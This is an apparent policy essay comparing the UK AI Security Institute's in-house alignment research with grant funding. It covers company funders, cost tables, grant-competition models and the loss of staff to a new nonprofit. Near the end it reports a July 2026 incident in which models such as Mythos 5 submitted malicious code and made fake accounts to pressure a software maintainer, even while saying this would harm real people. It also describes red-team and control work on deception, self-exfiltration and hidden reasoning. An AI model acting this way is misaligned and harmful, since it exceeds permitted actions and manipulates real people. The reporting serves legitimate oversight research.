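Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact their new work had. This held across fields and career stages, and for scientists who turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the paper had neglected the benefits of changing subject and other possible explanations for the result, such as changes in what journals prefer.

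The penalty could be partly social, since established researchers may overlook a good paper by a newcomer they don't know. This matters less to a government institute than to a university department, because the institute can read the paper itself. The penalty is still a reason not to judge newcomers to alignment by their first year.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft develop advanced AI models or depend on sales of them, and Amazon Web Services sells the computing that such models run on. All four would lose business if alignment research showed that current systems were unsafe to sell.

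The most direct way for a company to influence what gets studied would be to block a proposal it disliked. OpenAI said that it did not influence selection, which is easy to believe because its money arrived after the shortlist, but that statement covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belonged to the coalition from the launch, and UK AISI's guidance allowed every funder to score full applications by its own criteria. It is unclear from the guidance whether either company did so. Even without blocking proposals or changing scores, a company could change the mix of research if it can choose which approved projects to pay for.

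A company could also benefit from the limits on what the call funds. The fund pays for "mitigations", meaning ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI. A project showing that a popular training method can never be made safe isn't obviously a mitigation, though it might be more useful than one. But company money is hard to blame for this, because the government wanted the same thing. At the launch, it said that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. AISI's problem lists also allow for negative results, since the complexity questions invite proofs that an improvement is impossible.

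OpenAI argues in its announcement that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, while independent teams should explore conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas. It wants some of that outside work to be useful even if today's dominant methods fail. This division of labour is sensible, and close to the one AISI's own researchers arrived at. It also suits OpenAI, because evidence about its newest models stays inside the company while outsiders work on theory. If a government accepted the division entirely, the outside research it funded would not cover alignment problems in products people already use.

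Non-cash support can also influence what gets studied. UK AISI offers grant holders cloud computing and credits for using commercial models. Unlike theorists who don't need to run models, a team that relies on credits will tend to study the models the credits can buy, and in the ways the seller allows.

However, the fund's subjects look broader and more theoretical than a company would choose. They include complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, whereas Resolution's founders describe safety research inside the companies as mostly experimental and concentrated on too few ideas. The fund's emphasis on theory more likely came from AISI's staff and advisers. Two of the seven advisers on UK AISI's list, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise its pursuit of provable guarantees, and five of the seven are university professors. Companies can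 also influence the agenda without funding it. AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in problem lists from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Google DeepMind isn't a backer.

American medical research offers some evidence that outside interests affect what scientists study with public money. Myers's appendix describes work by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat on groups that lobby Congress about particular diseases. The lobbying affected which diseases members of Congress mentioned in spending bills, and those diseases often appeared later in the NIH's targeted grants. This influence wasn't necessarily harmful, because the groups lobbied more for diseases that caused more suffering and offered better scientific opportunities.

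After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH staff diluted the request by including a Zika vaccine in a broader call for proposals covering many dangerous pathogens. AISI's staff can protect researchers from sponsors in the same way, as long as they write the call and know the subject well enough to defend it. The comparison is loose, because patients' groups want cures for their own diseases, while an AI company might prefer that some questions go unanswered.

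The independent panel and the late arrival of OpenAI's money were reasonable safeguards in the first round. As far as the published figures show, no single company paid for most of the fund. AISI could do more to reassure doubters by publishing which funder paid for each project, whether that funder had scored it, and the subjects of the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected. Outsiders could then check whether company money went to research that was less awkward for the companies.

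A second gift would be riskier than the first. If the institute counted on it when planning another funding round, staff would have a reason to avoid subjects that might put the company off, even if the company never asked them to. The government could avoid this by paying for a minimum round itself and treating company money as a supplement.

### The pull of ministers and urgent work

Replacing company money with civil servants wouldn't make the agenda neutral, because ministers have their own reasons to prefer some findings. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government presented alignment research as a way to build public trust in technology that was reshaping public services and creating jobs. A staff researcher who concluded that the public should trust AI less would be working against the department's message, which a university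 researcher with the same result wouldn't need to consider. There is no sign that anyone at AISI has suppressed such a finding.

Urgent work probably displaces more alignment research than political pressure does. *Reflections on AISI* describes a spectrum from risks that are already here to risks that may never appear. Companies have built defences against present risks, such as people tricking a model into helping them make biological weapons, and AISI can try to break those defences. People still disagree about whether the danger that alignment research addresses is real. A team that can test a defence this month will find it easier to explain its value to a minister than one that may prove a theorem next year.

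Irving's own job also broadened. At first Irving spent about 80% of the time advising on safety cases, a narrow technical subject, and 20% on everything else. By the end, 20% went to alignment and 80% to advising most of AISI's research teams. Irving enjoyed the change, and it may have been the best use of a chief scientist, but it shows how an expert's time gets spread across many subjects inside a government institute. A grant holder at a university has distractions too, but doesn't usually have to advise on every new AI risk.

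Irving also reports that government friction at AISI decreased because teams that produced results gained more freedom to work in their own way. Irving was recruiting for AISI in the same essay and planned to stay on as an adviser, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. But the claim fits the model, in which a sensible employer interferes less with early-stage research. This freedom lasts only as long as the people in charge allow it, whereas a signed grant lasts until its end date even if the minister changes.

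Leaving the government gives researchers more freedom to speak publicly. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because "we might need to yell". They want to find methods that work, but they also plan to look for evidence that alignment is harder than people think, which they believe is easier to publicise from outside a company. They intend to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm. The founders don't extend their reasoning to government departments, but it applies there too, because civil servants can warn ministers in private but can't easily campaign publicly against their own government's policy.

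Though independent of any employer, Resolution will still have to satisfy donors, from whom its founders hope to raise an initial $100–150 million. The founders also expect to need AI companies' permission to use the newest models. They worry that urgent safety work will crowd out their longer-term research, as they think it has inside the companies. To resist this, they plan to make a portfolio of different bets part of the organisation's culture from the start, and to support and work with other independent organisations.

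Outside researchers can also all chase the same thing. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists choose between a technology they can sell now and one that may become valuable later. A scientist who improves the second technology may earn nothing, because someone else may surpass the work before anyone wants to buy it. Society would still benefit, since the next scientist can build on the earlier improvement. In the model, scientists left to themselves therefore put too little effort into the second technology.

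Myers adds that high switching costs can help here. A scientist stuck in an unfashionable field keeps it alive, which is very useful if the field turns out to matter. On this view, a funder benefits from not being able to move its grant holders easily. An institute that can reassign its whole staff in a week can put them all on the same urgent problem, and may find a year later that nobody has kept up the work it now needs.

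## What the same money buys by each route

Both routes mostly pay for people's time, so a natural unit for comparing them is the researcher-year, meaning one researcher's full-time work for a year. On fairly ordinary assumptions, £5 million pays for about 27 researcher-years inside AISI or about 44 through grants. Most of that difference comes from AISI's higher pay, and it nearly disappears if outside researchers earn the same.

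### Pay at AISI and outside it

AISI pays its research staff on five levels, from £65,000–£75,000 at Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7, according to the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advert that closed on 30 September 2026. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance" that can nearly double it. At Level 4, the base is £47,355 and the allowance brings the total to £85,000–£95,000. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base to the employee's pension but nothing on the allowance, so its contribution comes to about 15% of a typical Level 4 salary.

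The totals for the top three levels were the same in June 2025, when AISI was recruiting a manager for alignment researchers (the AI Security Institute's *Research Manager*). So pay for new recruits at those levels didn't rise in over a year of intense competition for AI researchers.

A researcher on a grant earns whatever the host organisation pays. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505–£51,465 for a two-year post in June 2026. The midpoint of that range is 31% below the midpoint of AISI's lowest band. The gap is close to the 20–30% pay discount that Stern found for jobs with more scientific freedom, but it doesn't measure the value of that freedom alone, because AISI presumably pays its allowance to compete with technology companies.

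### What £5 million pays for

The example below assumes that AISI pays researchers the middle of its Level 4 salary range and that grant holders pay £48,500, the middle of the Turing Institute's range. Both employers pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of salary above £5,000. The outside employer adds an assumed 15% for pensions. AISI has one Level 6 manager for every eight researchers. Outside, a professor who costs £120,000 a year spends a tenth of their time supervising each researcher.

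Overheads, such as offices and administration, add 20% to labour costs. This is the flat rate in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, and applying it to AISI's own staff is a guess. Computing costs £20,000 per researcher on both routes. AISI also spends 3% of the grant money on running the fund. UK Research and Innovation spends roughly the same share of its budget on operations, according to *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026).

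| Yearly cost per researcher | AISI staff | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £90,000 | £48,500 |
| Pension and National Insurance | £26,500 | £13,800 |
| Management or supervision | £21,300 | £12,000 |
| Overheads | £27,600 | £14,900 |
| Computing | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Total, rounded | £185,000 | £109,000 |
| Running the fund | – | £150,000 in all |
| **Researcher-years for £5 million** | **27** | **44** |

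At £109,000 per researcher, the Alignment Project's average award of at most £450,000 would pay for a team of about four for a year.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | AISI staff | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 44 |
| Outside researchers also earn £90,000 | 27 | 28 |
| The host's overheads equal its labour costs | 27 | 29 |
| Computing costs £100,000 per researcher | 19 | 26 |
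| Both routes need twice as much management | 24 | 39 |
| AISI hires at Level 3, on £70,000 | 32 | 44 |

Outside pay affects the comparison most, followed closely by the host's overheads. The overhead figure is uncertain because AISI lets hosts calculate their own rate, subject to its review, and a large university's full overhead costs can be far above 20%. ARIA offers a flat rate of 25% of labour costs plus 5% of other costs, which would reduce the grant figure only to 43 researcher-years. But AISI's own overheads may also be higher than 20%. If they too equalled labour costs, £5 million would pay for only 17 researcher-years in-house, and grants would again buy considerably more.

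Progress per researcher-year also varies. If AISI's researchers each achieved about two-thirds more than the average researcher on a grant, the two routes would be equally good value. Higher pay may well attract more experienced people, but a specialist in circuit complexity will probably shrink Bob's computation faster than a talented generalist would. Nobody has measured this difference in productivity for alignment research.

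### The time that applicants spend

A grant budget doesn't include the time people spend on applications, most of which fail. Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013), in *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, surveyed 285 researchers who had applied to Australia's main medical research fund in 2012. A proposal took an average of 34 working days of the team's combined time. Across all 3,727 proposals, that came to about 550 working years and AU$66 million in salaries, an amount equal to 14% of the funder's budget. The funder supported 21% of the proposals it reviewed.

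Spending longer on a proposal didn't make it more likely to win, and researchers who had submitted several couldn't predict which would succeed. The proposals ran to 80–120 pages, but only nine pages contained the key scientific information.

Other surveys give similar figures. Pollitt and colleagues estimated that applying for and reviewing British grants costs 13% of the money awarded, and that applicants bear 89% of that cost. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 days on the first submission. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) found that astronomers and psychologists in the United States spent an average of 171 hours, or about 23 days, on each proposal. All these figures depend on people's memories, and only 11% of the people Pollitt and colleagues contacted replied.

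The Alignment Project's first form was much shorter, with 1,200 words for its three main answers. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (Barnett, Herbert and colleagues, 2015) describes an Australian health fund that also set a 1,200-word limit. Its applicants spent an average of seven days on their applications.

If the Alignment Project's 800 applicants did the same, and the 101 on the shortlist spent another 25 days each, they used about 8,100 days, or 37 working years. At an assumed £80,000 a year, that time is worth £3 million, or 11% of the fund. Roughly three-quarters of it went into applications that failed. The short first form still saved a lot of time, because 25-day proposals from all 800 applicants would have taken 91 working years.

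£5 million in grants accounts for about seven working years of this time. Subtracting them lowers the grant figure from 44 researcher-years to about 38, still well above 27. This slightly overstates the loss, because 80% of the applicants Pollitt and colleagues surveyed said applying had improved their scientific thinking at least somewhat.

Hiring also takes up applicants' time, which is easy to overlook. AISI lists six stages for applicants, including a research interview and a technical assessment. If 50 people applied for each of 27 posts and spent an average of one day each, that would add up to six working years. AISI wouldn't have to repeat this every year, though, as long as the people it hired stayed.

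### The time that reviewers and sponsors spend

In Barnett and colleagues' scheme, a reviewer spent an average of 36 minutes on each short proposal. At that rate, reading 800 forms once takes 480 hours. Pollitt and colleagues found that a full review took a median of five hours, so three reviews of each of the 101 full proposals would take about 1,500 hours. If a Research Sponsor spent ten hours helping each shortlisted team, that would add 1,000 hours. The sponsors' monthly calls with funded teams add 1,440 hours a year.

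Together these come to less than three working years, which the 3% allowance for running the fund easily covers. The problem for an institute is that the work requires particular people at particular times. The sponsors' 1,000 hours fell within four weeks, enough to occupy nearly seven people full-time. Few people in Britain could have given that advice, and AISI also needed them for its own research.

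### Why a shorter form may not save much

In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) explain why applicants might spend just as long on a simpler application. In their mathematical model, the time applicants spend depends on how much a grant is worth and how many people are competing for it.

Each researcher has an idea of value *v* and chooses the strength, *x*, of the proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time, but a good idea is easier to write up. In the main example, writing displaces research worth *x*²/*v*, and the researcher recovers a third of that because writing sharpens the idea. The funder can support a share *p* of the ideas. Researchers keep improving their proposals as long as the better chance of winning is worth more than the extra time.

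Suppose reviewers can rank the proposals perfectly. Everyone with an idea good enough to win then writes a proposal just strong enough to make competing pointless for everyone else. If the weakest winning idea has value *v\**, a winner with an idea of value *v* wastes *v\**²/*v*. When fewer ideas can win, *v\** rises, and every winner has to work harder to stay ahead of better rivals. In the example, values run from 0.25 to 1 and good ideas are rarer than poor ones, which gives these averages:

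| Share funded | Value of a funded project | Research lost to writing | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

A more selective fund supports better projects, but the loss grows faster than the value. Prestige makes this worse, because it gives researchers another reason to compete but produces no science. If winning brings prestige worth 0.25 to the researcher, the loss at 7.5% rises to 0.96, and science would be better off without the competition.

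The Alignment Project funded about 7.5% of its applicants. Applicants spent an estimated £3 million worth of time competing for £27 million in grants, which suggests a much smaller loss than the last row of the table. That row isn't an estimate of the project's waste, because Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers to illustrate the model, not from data. The model also describes long-running competitions, in which people know the odds, and this was a first round. Imperfect reviewing reduces the waste too, because applicants have less reason to polish a proposal if reviewers can't tell the difference.

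Some evidence suggests the mechanism is real, however. Australia's medical research fund simplified its application form after 2012, but the total time researchers spent on applications rose from 574 working years to 614 in 2014, according to Medical Xpress' *Grant preparation blowout despite simplified NHMRC process* (2015). Two divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched to a two-stage process partly to reduce applicants' work. The change made little difference, and they later abandoned it.

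Seven days may be too low an estimate for the Alignment Project's first form, because the applicants who spent that long were competing for at most AU$80,000, while an Alignment Project grant could be worth £1 million. If the form took 14 days, the total would rise to 62 working years, worth about £5 million.

Gross and Bergstrom suggest rejecting the weak proposals and drawing lots among the rest. In their model, a lottery among the best 45% of proposals is as efficient as a competition that funds 45%, no matter how few proposals win the lottery. AISI could have used a lottery to choose among good proposals on the same problem. A single lottery for the whole fund would suit a safety case less well, because it could leave an important gap with no project.

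### Hiring speed against award speed

The Alignment Project took 29 weeks from launch to its public announcement of awards. AISI doesn't give a typical hiring time in its job adverts, but a plausible timetable is four weeks for advertising, eight for interviews, four for background checks and up to three months for the recruit to work their notice. That also comes to about 29 weeks. Higher levels of security clearance can take longer.

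A grant can involve both delays, because a professor without an available postdoc has to recruit one after the award. But awards can be much faster than the Alignment Project's, which took 23 weeks from the application deadline. Barnett and colleagues' fund told applicants the result within eight weeks, though it never handled more than 111 applications in a round and its grants were small.

Grants have a clearer advantage when an institute wants many people at once. AISI's technical staff grew to just over 100 in about its first 29 months, a net gain of three or four people a month. At that rate, adding 27 researchers would take about eight months, even if every recruit worked on alignment. If each of its 60 grants paid for a team of four, the Alignment Project funded about 240 people through one selection process.

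The comparison changes if the institute already has suitable staff. Suppose it can move 27 researchers onto a new question today, or pay for 44 outside researchers who start in seven months. The outside researchers won't catch up in total work done until about month 18. By then the staff will have cost more, and their previous projects will have stopped.

### What grants add

The Alignment Project's other backers added to the research that public money could fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million alone added about 26p to every £1 from everyone else. If £5 million of public grants attracted extra money at the same rate, the combined money would pay for about 56 researcher-years instead of 44. AISI could hardly have used OpenAI's money for its own salaries, because OpenAI would then have been paying the people who test its models.

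This is a gain only if the partners wouldn't otherwise have paid for similar work. If OpenAI would have given £5.6 million to outside alignment researchers anyway, AISI improved the selection but didn't increase the amount of research. Neither OpenAI nor AISI has published anything that would settle this.

Grants also reach people who wouldn't take a job at AISI. UK AISI reported a grant to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who hold named chairs at Yale and MIT, to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a training method designed to make its results more predictable. The four are unlikely to give up those positions for a job in London that pays at most £145,000. But a grant can pay for a tenth of a professor's time, which is often all an institute needs.

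Location is probably a bigger obstacle than nationality. In adverts from May 2026, the AI Security Institute asked researchers on one team to come in three days a week. It reserved some engineering posts on chemical and biological risks for UK nationals who could get security clearance, but said it might be able to hire people of any nationality for its other research jobs. The Alignment Project accepted researchers in any country. But American universities often pay more and charge higher overheads than the example assumes, so a grant there may buy fewer researcher-years.

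The last advantage of a grant is that it ends on an agreed date, so a funder can stop supporting a line of research without making anyone redundant. But a postdoc funded by the grant still has to find another job, and AISI's rules don't allow hosts to use the grant for unfair dismissal payments or other compensation. AISI can also hire people temporarily, and has advertised a six-month research post on its Human Influence team.

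### What staff add

An institute can redirect its own staff without a new competition or agreement. When the Berkeley and Texas theorists found the error in the definition of stability, an AISI researcher could have switched to the corrected version the same day. A grant holder who had promised results based on the old definition would have needed to agree new milestones with the Research Sponsor, because the monthly payments depended on the milestones. AISI also refused to cover contingency costs, so a team couldn't set money aside for a change of plan.

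Each of these changes is small, and a good sponsor would probably agree to most of them. They matter more when a field moves quickly. If an institute expects to change a project's question three times in a year, it is effectively directing the work and would do better to employ the researcher.

Grants also need in-house staff to choose and supervise them. AISI's 2025 advert for an Alignment Team manager listed finding and supervising the best outside projects among the team's duties, alongside its own research. The £150,000 for running the fund in the example would cover less than one such manager, including overheads, so it is enough only if AISI can use small amounts of time from people it already employs. An institute with no alignment researchers would have to hire several before it could judge its first application, and an institute whose experienced staff left could lose its ability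 to choose grants as well as its own research.

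## Whether expertise builds up inside government

An institute can keep funding outside researchers after its own researchers leave, but it may gradually stop understanding the work it funds. In 2026, AISI lost several of the people who had planned, chosen and supervised its alignment grants.

### Absorptive capacity

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who study how companies innovate, used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms gain much of that knowledge as a by-product of their own research. A company without chemists, for example, could subscribe to every chemistry journal and still miss a paper that matters to it. This helps explain why some companies do basic research even though their competitors can read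 the results for free, because doing the research keeps them able to follow work at universities.

Their model of a firm, leaving out the parts about competitors, comes down to one line:

K = M + γT

What an organisation ends up knowing (K) depends on its own research (M) and on how much of the research done elsewhere (T) it can absorb. The share it can absorb (γ, from 0 to 1) rises as it does more research of its own.

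Suppose γ = M/(M + 10) and outside teams do 240 researcher-years of work, about what the Alignment Project's 60 teams would do in a year if each had four members.

| Researchers on staff | Share of outside work absorbed | Outside work absorbed | Total knowledge gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 33% | 80 | 85 |
| 10 | 50% | 120 | 130 |
| 27 | 73% | 175 | 202 |

The formula for γ is invented, but the first few researchers are the most valuable under any formula of this general shape. If five of the ten people in the third row leave, the institute loses five researcher-years of its own work and can no longer use 40 researcher-years of other people's work.

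A real institute's share would be above zero, because officials can read summaries and AISI's technical staff know a lot about AI even if they have never worked on debate. But that knowledge only helps if it is closely related to the research. Someone who tests whether models can carry out cyber-attacks won't necessarily notice a bad definition of stability.

Outside theorists found an error in a definition in the prover-estimator paper that the people who wrote it had missed, so in-house expertise doesn't guarantee against mistakes. But Irving and the other original authors understood the correction and published a new version with the theorists who had found the error. An institute with nobody who could follow the proof would have had to ask someone else whether the critics were right.

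Cohen and Levinthal also warned against relying on one expert to interpret outside developments for everyone else. Colleagues need to know enough to use what the expert tells them, and one person can't follow everything in a fast-changing field. They thought a firm that stopped investing in such a field might never catch up, because it would no longer recognise what it was missing.

Irving gave other governments similar advice in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Irving recommended that a new institute do some research of its own to build technical capacity, but not try to test for nearly every risk, as AISI does. Institutes could then pool their evidence with that of nonprofits. By this standard, Canada's weak point is that the institute at the centre may have no researchers to interpret the alignment research the country funds, rather than how little it funds.

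### What a funder learns from a grant

An institute that funds outside research learns a lot from applications before it pays anyone. AISI received more than 800, which gave it an unusually wide view of who wanted to work on alignment, which problems they thought they could solve, and which problems nobody wanted to work on. Many of the ideas in those applications will never be published. The people who read the applications could pass on only some of what they learned in a summary.

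After the award, the institute sees much less. If each monthly call takes two hours, a Research Sponsor spends 24 hours a year on a project, while a team of four working full-time spends about 6,600. The sponsor's time is less than half of one per cent of the team's, and the sponsor hears mostly what the team chooses to mention. Unlike the teams, though, a sponsor with several projects has the chance to notice that two projects are stuck on the same problem.

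UK AISI asked for a final report on each project's outcomes, main findings and deliverables, with financial and impact assessments where required. It planned to provide a template to keep the reports consistent. A team could describe everything that went wrong in its report, but a team that is paid by milestones and hopes for more money has little reason to say much about the approaches that failed.

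Dead ends can be the most useful part of doing research. Irving told 80,000 Hours how researchers discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates between people about the answers to physics problems, with a human judge who hadn't seen the problems' context. Barnes kept finding ways for dishonest debaters to win and quickly changing the rules to stop them. Eventually the dishonest debaters began winning with arguments so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, and Barnes couldn't fix that. A final report could describe the unsolved problem in a paragraph, but someone who had sat through the earlier rounds would also know which obvious remedies had failed, and would be more skeptical of a company's new debate rules.

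Practical skill is even harder to put in a report. When Guan and Hou tried and failed to train small models through debate, they published a detailed account of the failure, which most teams don't do. Readers can learn from it that the training didn't work, but a researcher who has run such an experiment also learns to inspect the subclaims early, before wasting four days of computing, and could ask a company to show its subclaims.

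Closer contact with their teams would help sponsors build expertise. AISI allowed sponsors to meet their teams in person to review progress. A sponsor would probably learn more from two weeks of working with a team than from a year of calls. Doing that for all 60 projects would take 120 weeks, so AISI would have to choose the few it most needed to understand.

### One team for both routes

The Alignment Project depended on the AI Security Institute's own researchers from the start. According to the institute's 2025 advert for an Alignment Team manager, the team that chose and supervised outside projects was also responsible for writing safety case sketches. Irving led the team's research, and the new manager would help recruit specialists, "often world-leading experts in their domain".

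It makes sense for the same people to do in-house research and review grant proposals. A researcher who has tried to fill a gap in a safety case knows whether an applicant's idea is new, and an applicant's questions may expose a problem with how the researcher stated the gap. Separate grant staff would have saved the researchers time, but would have had to consult them on every difficult proposal.

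The demand on researchers' time was concentrated in certain months. Coaching shortlisted applicants, estimated earlier at 1,000 hours, would take up two-thirds of ten researchers' working time for four weeks. The monthly calls would then take about 8% of their time while all 60 projects were running. The true burden is uncertain because the team may have been larger or smaller than ten, and AISI could have used sponsors from other teams. It was probably tolerable over a full year but very disruptive in the autumn of 2025, because it is hard to make progress on proofs between meetings.

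Some of that time still contributed to research, because a sponsor who helps a learning theorist sharpen a question does part of the theorist's work and learns some learning theory. Nobody can say which proofs the team would have finished if it had spent the time on its own research. The team chose to work this way, and Irving described its approach to 80,000 Hours as "kind of a bet on field building", meaning that the team hoped to get more done by drawing other people into alignment than by working alone.

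AISI was vulnerable to staff departures because the same people did the research and managed the grants. Anyone who left took knowledge of both.

### The departures

In May 2026, AISI's chief scientist, Irving, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would soon leave the institute, where he had worked since April 2024, citing family reasons. He was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, would start a nonprofit for alignment research, and would continue to advise AISI. He later told 80,000 Hours that being in the United States was better for his partner, and that the Bay Area and London were the only two places where he could do this work.

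Much of Irving's farewell essay argues for joining the government. Within days of arriving, Irving was asked to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. Irving thought the range of useful things a government could do about AI had seemed to shrink after that, but had recently "expanded enormously". The essay ends by inviting experienced research directors to "come and do my job".

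Irving also told 80,000 Hours that some governments listen only to other governments, so AISI would present its own research to them together with work by METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models. He said officials paid more attention to the combined research than they would have paid to the nonprofits alone. This was a direct use of absorptive capacity, because AISI's staff had to know which outside research was worth including.

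Irving's case for independent research is compatible with this praise. In the essay, he writes that AISI's work sometimes benefits from AISI being part of the government, and sometimes only from its being an independent organisation with talented people. A nonprofit can offer the second advantage too. Debate theory benefits mostly from the second, while advice on the wording of an international commitment benefits from the first.

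The new organisation launched in June as Sequent, with seven founders. Three came from AISI:

- **Geoffrey Irving**, the chief scientist.
- **Jacob Pfau**, who had helped to write the debate safety case sketch and had presented the plan to fund specialists.
- **Alex Holness-Tofts**, who had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile by a training programme for AI safety researchers.

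The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, the nonprofit that had worked with the Alignment Team. More researchers from both groups were joining them, though the founders didn't say how many. The founders expected different lines of research to progress faster in one organisation, so they planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley. Its research directors would choose their own topics and staff, and report to Irving.

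They changed their name to Resolution after their earlier name clashed with another start-up's. Irving explained that the new name comes partly from a standard method of generating proofs in logic.

Resolution then announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder. The basic grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift to the Alignment Project, the whole grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

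Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to the confirmed grant, while the Alignment Project took 29 weeks from launch to awards. The two aren't really comparable, because AISI had to choose fairly among hundreds of applicants, many of whom it didn't know, while Coefficient Giving was deciding on a single team led by some of the best-known people in the field.

None of this establishes why the group left AISI. Irving gave a personal reason, which may not apply to the others. In their launch post, the founders explain why they preferred a new organisation to an AI company, but they don't compare the new organisation with staying in government. AISI also said it was unlikely to run a similar funding round in 2026, but neither AISI nor the founders have linked that to the departures.

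### Who does alignment work at AISI now

AISI kept some of the people who had worked on the plan. Benjamin Hilton, one of the debate sketch's four authors, was the hiring manager for a new AISI team when the institute advertised for someone to lead its work on the risks of AI agents. In the middle of the year, Joseph Bloom was leading another team that did closely related work. It is unclear how many of the Alignment Team's other members stayed.

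It is also unclear who supervises the 60 grants. In August 2026, the fund's website still offered grant holders support from "AISI's Alignment team", including an expert to discuss ideas with, but UK AISI did not name anyone. If a sponsor left, a replacement would have had to take over projects whose goals and milestones the first sponsor had helped to set, without having heard the conversations that explained the written agreement.

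AISI's adverts and publications from June 2026 onwards give a better picture of its own research.

| Group at AISI | Main work related to alignment |
|---|---|
| Alignment sub-team of the Red Team | Finding and explaining misaligned behaviour in advanced models, before and after release |
| Control sub-team of the Red Team | Testing measures meant to contain a model that tries to cause harm |
| Model Transparency | Checking whether tests and monitoring still work when models recognise tests or hide their reasoning |
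| Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations | Working out how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it |

The Red Team's alignment researchers look for deception, sabotage of research and attempts by a model to copy itself out of a company's control. They also try to trace such behaviour to deeper causes, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*. One possible cause is instrumental convergence, the tendency of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, to be useful for very different goals. The team shares its findings with companies' safety staff, who can use them to change how the companies train their models.

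Model Transparency is particularly relevant to absorptive capacity. The job in the AI Security Institute's advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed on 7 June 2026, includes reviewing companies' safety cases and analysing their claims about alignment before they decide to release a model. It also includes experiments on models that anyone can download, such as reproducing a case in which a model that learned to cheat in training began to misbehave in other ways. The people who judge the companies' claims therefore have recent experience of doing similar experiments, a combination that few grants could produce.

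A serious incident during tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how quickly such a group can respond. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), models took unauthorised actions against real people during a test of their hacking skills. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reported no real-world harm.

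AISI's researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation and studied what the model did and how it reasoned. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model appears to think nothing is real.

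AISI finished this work about three months after the incident, less than half the time the Alignment Project took to choose its grants. Outside researchers could have run the experiments, but AISI would first have had to find them and share the details of a security failure. Outsiders would have been more independent, because AISI was partly investigating its own mistake. Anthropic did a separate analysis, but it also had an interest in the answer.

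AISI still does alignment research in late 2026, but most of the work it describes is about detecting and understanding misalignment in today's models. The 2025 team also looked for ways to build systems that wouldn't misbehave in the first place, and employed or tried to recruit complexity theorists, game theorists and learning theorists for that purpose. AISI did both kinds of work before the departures, so one didn't simply replace the other.

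Recruitment at the AI Security Institute (AISI) points the same way. In October 2026, AISI listed eight openings, and the only one under the heading "Alignment" was for a lead on the new agentic risk team. AISI wanted that team to draw on expertise found only inside government, especially among national security staff. Vacancies show where an institute wants to grow but reveal little about what its existing staff do. Still, the list showed no sign of a drive to rebuild a theory group, although AISI did have an open invitation to potential research directors.

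AISI may have trouble recruiting senior researchers. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it finds talented junior people much easier to hire, and that they would benefit from advice from more experienced colleagues.

### Where the expertise went

The strongest reason to think AISI lost something important comes from the people who left. In their launch post, the founders of Sequent write that research takes judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire it through "long experience and intensive mentorship". They were explaining why AI models can't yet do their job, but a government institute faces the same difficulty. AISI still has the agenda, the debate sketch, the lists of problems and the published proofs, but a new member of staff can't learn from them which of the listed problems are no longer worth working on.

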